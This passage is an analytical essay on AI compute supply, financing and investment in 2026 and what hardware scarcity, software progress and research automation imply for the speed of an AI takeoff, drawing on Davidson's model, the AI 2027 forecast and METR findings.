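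Nebius, which rents out AI chips, abandoned a high-yield bond in October but obtained a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup, secured against its assets. Mark (2026) reports in an investment blog post, *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off*, that three companies in the data-centre business paused or withdrew plans to list their shares in a single week that month. One was SB Energy, which had leased OpenAI the planned 10-gigawatt campus two months earlier. At Patel's rate that campus would cost about $500 billion, so its builders need investors to return.

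None of this had yet stopped the largest companies. Morgan Stanley expected the four biggest hyperscalers to keep to their plans and firms with lower credit ratings to limit theirs, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026). The sell-off had lasted only a few weeks, and most of the data centres due to open in 2027 were already funded.

Around the start of December, The Information reported that Nvidia servers were going unsold and that rental rates, which had risen in the spring, were falling. If electricity were the main limit, servers might have gone unsold, but chips that were already running should have become more expensive to rent. Together, these signs suggest that buyers lacked money or customers. They could also mean that new chips were finally arriving fast enough to lower the price of old ones.

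### Whether willingness to spend still matters

Companies' earlier reluctance to spend more may have contributed to the shortage of AI computing in 2026. By then they were spending nearly everything they earned and still could not get enough, so supply seemed to have replaced willingness to spend as the limit. But that spring, several labs told Albergotti they feared they had spent too little on computing, and some had not expected demand to rise so quickly. Only a few months earlier, investors had worried that the spending was a bubble.

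Anthropic had been one of the cautious buyers, so in the third quarter it bought extra computing on short contracts, which it told investors cost "significantly more" than its long-term deals. Nolan reports that Anthropic gave the higher cost as the main reason for an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. That explanation is incomplete, because a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations was larger than the loss. But Anthropic's adjusted margin, which excludes that charge, also fell, from 19% to 15%.

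Large sites and factories take years to build, so a company's caution can later look like a physical shortage. Nobody could have bought much more capacity in April 2026 for delivery that month, but more orders in 2024 would probably have produced more capacity by then. Companies' willingness to invest has little effect on total supply in the same quarter but greatly affects it two or three years later.

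One way to tell the limits apart is to ask what a company would do with another $10 billion. Microsoft might have been unable to spend it in 2026 because its suppliers were late. Nebius would presumably have spent it, since it had been trying to borrow. Google, Amazon and Meta could have borrowed it at only slightly higher rates than in the summer, so they can still partly choose their 2027 budgets. But their shareholders influence that choice, and Amazon's investors were disappointed with its October results despite its promises of growth.

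For a single training run, willingness matters even more. Renting 200,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour, enough for the independent analyst's largest run of 2026, costs:

200,000 × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $0.86 billion

A run costing $860 million would take up less than 2% of OpenAI's computing bill for the year. A run ten times larger would cost $8.6 billion, or 17%. If OpenAI already had enough suitable chips in one place, it would have to give up some experiments and customers to do the larger run, but it would not need new financing or more power. A shortage of capital can stop a lab's total computing from growing long before it makes one large run unaffordable.

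### How much of national income AI could take

According to Epoch AI, AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, a sum equal to about 3% of American GDP and almost 1% of world GDP. The 3% figure is almost four times the share of American GDP that NASA received at the height of the Apollo programme. Much of the AI spending takes place outside the United States or pays for foreign equipment, so the 3% figure exaggerates the burden on the United States, while the 1% figure probably understates it.

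Spending can rise faster than income for a while by taking money from other uses. The table assumes that AI investment is $1 trillion in 2027 and grows 70% a year after that, while US nominal GDP grows 5% a year. The last column compares the annual increase in AI investment with the annual increase in GDP.

| Year | AI investment | Share of American GDP | Increase as a share of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
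| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | 3% | |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | 5% | 42% |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion | 8% | 68% |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | 13% | 110% |

If AI investment grew 70% a year, its increase in 2030 would exceed all the growth in American income that year. The United States would then have to cut other spending, attract much more foreign money, or grow faster. If AI investment doubled every year, this would happen in 2029. The same calculation for the whole world gives about 2033 at 70% growth and 2031 if investment doubles every year.

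Investors are likely to stop sooner unless AI earns much more. Google says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. An industry that spends $1 trillion a year on such assets will eventually have to replace almost that much every year, and its customers will have to cover the cost. Some will do so by buying advertising and ordinary cloud services. Anthropic, one of the two labs driving the demand, had annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

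## What scarce hardware implies for the speed of takeoff

Spending that rises 70% a year is extraordinary for an industry of this size, but it is slow compared with the hundredfold jump that Jones feared in 2020. The difference matters for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. During a ten-year takeoff, developers and governments could learn from each generation of models' failures before the next generation arrived, whereas in a takeoff of a few months they would have to rely on the safeguards they already had.

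In the argument that an overhang makes takeoff fast, a company's largest training run uses a hundredth of the chips it could obtain. The company then finds a good reason to scale up, such as a model that does useful research on its own. It spends three months gathering chips and three months training, and ends up with a model trained with a hundred times the compute of the last one. After GPT-3, an increase that large took more than three years.

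A company with no spare compute must wait for new factories and power stations before it can get more. The table shows how long a hundredfold increase in compute takes at different growth rates. The last rate combines two assumptions from AI 2027's compute forecast, that growth in chip production slows to 1.25-fold a year after 2027 and that chips improve 1.35-fold a year.

| Annual growth in compute | Where the rate comes from | Years for a hundredfold increase |
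|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Largest known runs, 2023–2025 | 2.9 |
| 3.4-fold | Leading company in AI 2027's forecast | 3.8 |
| 2.5-fold | New AI chips sold since 2024 | 5.0 |
| 1.7-fold | New AI chips after 2027, on AI 2027's assumptions | 8.8 |

Spare compute alone does not guarantee a jump in capability. The developer also needs a training method that works at the larger scale, and extra compute must still make models much better. Grok 4 had the largest training run with a public compute estimate, but it was not clearly better than its rivals, so developers cannot assume that either condition will hold.

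Scarce hardware prevents a fast takeoff that depends on adding chips, but it makes takeoff slow only if nothing else can substitute for them. AI also improves through software, which here covers better algorithms, better training data and more efficient use of chips. If software could become a hundred times more efficient within months, slow growth in chip production would hardly matter.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

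In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, built an economic model that includes both routes. His report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by its economic value, and AI that could do all of it. The model measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware:

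effective compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

The user of the model must estimate how much effective compute it takes to automate all tasks and how much it takes to automate the first 20%. Davidson's central guess was that full automation takes about 10,000 times as much. Other inputs include how fast investors can raise spending, how much research it takes to improve chips and software, and how much the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the rest.

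The three parts of the equation then reinforce one another. As AI does more valuable work, investors pay for more chips, and labs put a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. AI also starts to do some of the research on chips and software, so a dollar buys more computing and each FLOP achieves more. This makes the next model more capable, so it can take over more of the research. Better chip designs help only after a delay, because manufacturing the chips takes time. Davidson thought takeoff had about a 50% chance of lasting less than three years and about a 25% chance of lasting less than a year.

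A simpler calculation, without the feedback, shows how the result depends on how much spending can still grow. Suppose FLOP per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year and software efficiency normally grows threefold a year, the rates Epoch AI used to calculate the best length for a training run. The table gives the time needed for a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. If software progress runs at double speed, efficiency grows ninefold a year because it triples every six months.

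| Spending on the largest run | Growth in software efficiency | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3-fold a year | 6.6 |
| Rises 100-fold at once, then stays constant | 3-fold a year | 3.3 |
| Grows 3-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 3.7 |
| Constant | 9-fold a year | 3.7 |
| Grows 3-fold a year | 9-fold a year | 2.6 |

A hundredfold overhang halves the wait, because it supplies two of the four tenfold increases at once. Doubling the speed of software research shortens the wait almost as much, and exactly as much as tripling spending every year would. A forecaster who is confident that spending cannot grow further can therefore still expect a fairly fast takeoff if AI speeds up research.

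Spending had far more room to grow when Davidson wrote. The computing for GPT-4's final run cost between $40 million and $143 million, so a trillion-dollar run would have cost at least 7,000 times as much. The largest run that the independent analyst projected for 2026 costs about $860 million, and a trillion-dollar run would cost about 1,200 times as much. The supply of chips would limit growth much sooner, because all the chips working worldwide at the end of 2025 could have done only 60 to 80 of the projected 2026 runs at once.

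When labs raise spending before takeoff, the first highly capable systems arrive sooner, but labs have less room to raise spending further during takeoff. The heavy investment of 2023 to 2026 may therefore make takeoff start sooner and run more slowly than it would have if companies had held back and then raised spending all at once.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 describes a very fast takeoff even though its compute forecast assumes little sudden growth in hardware. Romeo Dean, who wrote the forecast in April 2025, estimated that chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year and chips would improve 1.35-fold a year, so total compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, the world's stock of AI compute would rise from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production until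 then, and ordinary chip factories to become the main limit only afterwards, when AI was taking about 40% of TSMC's most advanced output.

The leading company, growing 3.4-fold a year, would have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, drawing around 10 gigawatts.

Hardware has grown faster than AI 2027 projected. The forecast was 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that there were 20 million. AI 2027 projected 40 million for the end of 2026, but the total will reach about 52 million if recent growth continues. OpenAI is even further ahead of the forecast. A leader that started with 500,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025 and grew 3.4-fold a year would have had 1.25 million by December, while OpenAI had about 1.74 million. However, the forecast was too optimistic about spare capacity at ordinary chip factories. AI was already taking nearly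 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, although it took much less of the older 5-nanometre process that the forecast also counted.

Even growth of 3.4-fold a year is far too slow to produce the scenario's takeoff, in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within 2027. If that required Davidson's 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, hardware would supply a factor of 3.4 and software would have to supply a factor of almost 3,000. Software normally improves threefold a year, so it would have to make more than seven years of progress in one year.

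In the scenario, Dean expected the leading company to be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model as AI researchers by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on only 6% of its chips. Another 35% would go to experiments and 20% to generating training data. This is the older kind of overhang, in which the hardware to run many AI systems already exists when the software arrives, and it doesn't depend on slack in training.

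A rough calculation suggests that a large workforce of this kind is plausible. Processing a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. Chips that train a model on 100 trillion tokens in 90 days could therefore process 300 trillion with the finished model in the next 90 days, or 39 million a second. Generating text uses chips much less efficiently, so suppose they generate tokens at a tenth of that rate. Dean equates human thinking speed with ten words a second, which is about 13 tokens. The chips from one training run could then run the equivalent of about 300,000 people thinking at that speed.

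Those AI workers would have very little hardware for experiments. If the leading company had 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents and used 35% of them for experiments, each of Dean's million copies would have five to seven. But a copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person would have ideas to test 50 times as often, so this is equivalent to about an eighth of a chip per human-speed researcher. OpenAI's 285,000 research chips in 2024 came to 57 per researcher even if it had 5,000 researchers, more than 400 times as many. Whether takeoff can be fast without more hardware depends largely on how much the number of chips per researcher matters.

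### Progress on fixed hardware

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software faster and faster while the number of chips stays roughly constant. Many models of it turn on one parameter, which Davidson defines as follows:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress fades.

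The calculation is too simple because research needs chips as well as researchers. Efficiency gains multiply the AI workforce, but a lab with fixed hardware still has the same machines for experiments. Better software lets the lab run more experiments of a given size on those machines, but it can't run many more at the size of its largest model if that model keeps growing to use all the available hardware.

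Economists describe such trade-offs with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour and compute start out equally important, and both are measured as multiples of their present amounts, the standard formula is:

research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

With compute fixed at 1, the formula gives the results in the table. When σ is exactly 1, effort is the square root of labour.

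| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing hardware, is 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could only double the research effort, but if it is 1 or more, enough researchers could make up for any shortage of chips. Economists who study labour and machinery in ordinary industries usually estimate values below 1, which is one reason many of them doubt that AI research could accelerate much on fixed hardware.

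Ordinary industries may be a poor guide to AI research, but direct estimates for AI labs support opposite conclusions. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of researchers and chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. Their basic calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace chips. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense here, so the result is effectively zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without extra chips.

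Data from four labs is too little to settle the question, and the results conflict because of a single assumption about whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they can, they can work around a shortage of chips. They can also choose their experiments more carefully, stop failing ones earlier and write more efficient code. None of this helps much if an idea's value becomes clear only at the scale of the largest runs.

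Some of the most valuable algorithmic innovations of the past have an advantage that grows with compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations they tested in small models, together with others from published work, explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from innovations that help more at larger scale, above all the switch to the transformer. A lab that could not enlarge its training runs would have gained much less from the same discoveries.

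The experiments by Patel and Han suggest a similar conclusion. They measured a 44-fold gain in small models over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold rate in the calculations above. They used only public methods and data, and scored their models with ten fairly easy tests, so the figure may miss improvements in harder skills. But the researchers who produced those methods had more chips to experiment with each year, so the figure could overstate what they would have achieved on fixed hardware.

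Davidson accepts that such innovations weaken the case for a software explosion but expects the effect to be small. He argues that labs probably measure efficiency gains every few months, and training compute does not grow much in that time. He illustrates the bias with invented numbers for two models a year apart. A lab trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. To match the new model, the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. But if the lab had trained the new model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods could have matched it with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5-fold.

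A correction of that size lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore *r*, by about 24%. An *r* of 2 would fall to about 1.5 and still produce an explosion, but an *r* of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and the feedback loop would die out. With only a few months between measurements, the correction should be smaller, so it would change the outcome only if *r* were close to 1. Davidson wants labs to publish data that would show whether to expect an explosion.

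### AI's effect on research in 2026

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an assessment of research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. It attributed most of the increase to AI's work on research and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up.

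Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of the pace rules out the strictest claims about compute bottlenecks, because AI assistance could not have doubled it if extra labour were useless without extra chips. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, which he always considered more plausible. The figures for σ support that caution. Ten times the labour raises research effort between 1.8-fold and 4.6-fold across the values in the table, so early gains look similar whether the eventual limit is 2 or infinity.

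Anthropic's stock of chips also grew almost sixfold in 2025, so the doubling is not a clean test of extra labour without extra chips. Compute was growing quickly during METR's comparison period too, so the growth in chips may not explain much of the change. It is also unclear how much AI increased the labour. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as many lines of code with help from its Mythos model, but code is only one part of research. If labour had risen eightfold, the doubling would imply a σ of about 0.6 under the formula, which would limit any further speed-up on fixed hardware to less than another doubling. The true increase was probably smaller, which would imply a higher σ.

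A change in training methods could also have caused the speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold acceleration in 2024, when the lab introduced reasoning models. AI agents could not yet do much research at the time. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year but a similar one in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

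Epoch AI also links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models. It found a speed-up on three of four measures of ability, but not on an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Labs had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks with such limits, so the faster progress on the other three measures may reflect what labs trained for rather than faster research overall.

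The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation well, but METR had access to information from inside Anthropic, some of which the company removed from the published report. Davidson allows for both causes. He thinks part of the recent progress came because reinforcement learning made improvement easier, not because labs put more effort into research. That would still raise his estimate of *r*, since each doubling of effort produced more progress than expected. But the higher estimate would be less useful for predicting future progress if reinforcement learning was a one-time discovery.

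### Whether hardware explains the fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining record looks like stronger evidence of acceleration. Cotra and Denain calculated for METR that the loss on OpenAI's code fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as in the preceding four years. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

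The world's total stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, slower than the average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so faster growth in supply cannot have caused such a change. But OpenAI could have put far more of its own chips into pretraining than before.

The scaling laws give a way to check. Over a small range, each doubling of effective compute lowers the loss by roughly the same amount. For loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute must double seven times as often. If it used to grow by a factor of *x* each year, it must now grow by *x*⁷:

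| Earlier annual growth in effective pretraining compute | Growth needed for loss to fall 4 times as fast | 7 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| 1.4-fold | 4-fold | 11-fold | 29-fold |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 128-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 3-fold | 81-fold | 2,200-fold | 59,000-fold |

The answer therefore depends on how slowly OpenAI was progressing before. GPT-5.5, from early 2026, was no better at predicting text than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI lists at about three times GPT-4's compute. Spread over the three years after GPT-4, that threefold increase is about 1.4-fold growth a year. The required rate is then 11-fold a year, or about sixfold between February and November 2026. A run with six times the chip-hours of GPT-4.5 would need about 500,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, less than a third of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025.

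On those figures, hardware OpenAI already had could explain the whole acceleration. But GPT-4.5 may have used several times more compute than Epoch AI's list suggests, and it probably benefited from better methods than GPT-4. If effective compute had been doubling every year, the required increase from February to November would be almost fortyfold. That would take more than 3 million H100-equivalents for 90 days, nearly twice OpenAI's stock at the start of the year, so most of the improvement would have to come from software.

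A mixture of the two seems most likely, which agrees with gw's account of a research breakthrough followed by larger runs. gw says other explanations must do better than this one, and criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out.

Anthropic's loss curve supports gw's view to some extent. According to Techkoll, METR observes that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR says this may be because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. A lab that has fallen behind its own trend has more catching up to do. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because the labs measured their models on different data.

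The ECI and METR's own capability index show no break in trend in early 2026, even though the loss fell sharply. Three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation in a note published on 5 December, which had less review than METR's reports. They proposed that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while the loss barely changes, as it did with OpenAI's first reasoning models. OpenAI's later gains in pretraining would then have replaced this source of progress, leaving the overall pace about the same.

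Kaplan makes a similar point about Anthropic's models, and Techkoll reports seeing large gains from reinforcement learning with almost no change in loss. A sevenfold acceleration in pretraining therefore doesn't mean that AI as a whole is advancing seven times as fast. The acceleration is useful evidence about takeoff mainly because OpenAI apparently went from stagnant pretraining to much larger effective runs in about half a year, during a worldwide chip shortage.

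### What could still produce a jump

OpenAI could do that because a lab's largest run does not have to grow at the same rate as the world's chip supply. A lab that finds a method worth scaling can take chips from experiments and inference. If the analyst is right about the largest run of early 2026, OpenAI's whole stock of chips could have supported a run about nine times as large, though stopping all its other work would have been very expensive.

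Merging OpenAI and Anthropic would have created a lab with about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only 1.7 times OpenAI's total. The American government could have gathered 9 to 12 million, enough for 45 to 60 times the analyst's run. Such a project would come close to the old hundredfold jump, but only once, and the lab would first need methods that worked at that size. China could have done the same, and AI 2027 predicts that it will combine its share of the world's computing in a single national project. A tenth of the chips working at the end of 2025 would have given that project 1.2 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than OpenAI had.

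A pause in training could create a new overhang. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs agree on limits for pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that labs would have more reason to push reinforcement learning and could use the time to find better ways to train. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold and software efficiency threefold during a one-year pause, the first run afterwards could use almost eight times as much effective compute as the last run before it. After a two-year pause, it could use about 60 times as much. Raising the limit in small steps would let labs use the same resources gradually.

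AI could also speed up the supply of hardware. The quickest way is to use existing chips more fully. Raising utilisation from 40% to 60% would make every run 50% larger within weeks, but even perfect utilisation would give only a 2.5-fold increase. Better chip designs could bring larger gains but would take longer to arrive. AI 2027 predicts that AI design work will make little difference by the end of 2027, raising the average new chip's performance for its size from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, partly because labs will use most of their AI researchers on software.

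If AI later doubled the pace of chip improvement, from 1.35-fold to about 1.8-fold a year, the computing power of new chips would grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. A hundredfold increase would then take 3.8 years instead of five. For growth to be much faster, AI would have to help build the factories and the machines inside them. Software can plan a factory or find faults on a production line, but people still have to pour the concrete and polish the mirrors for ASML's lithography machines. A takeoff that begins with software would reach those industries last, unless it also produced robots that could do the work.
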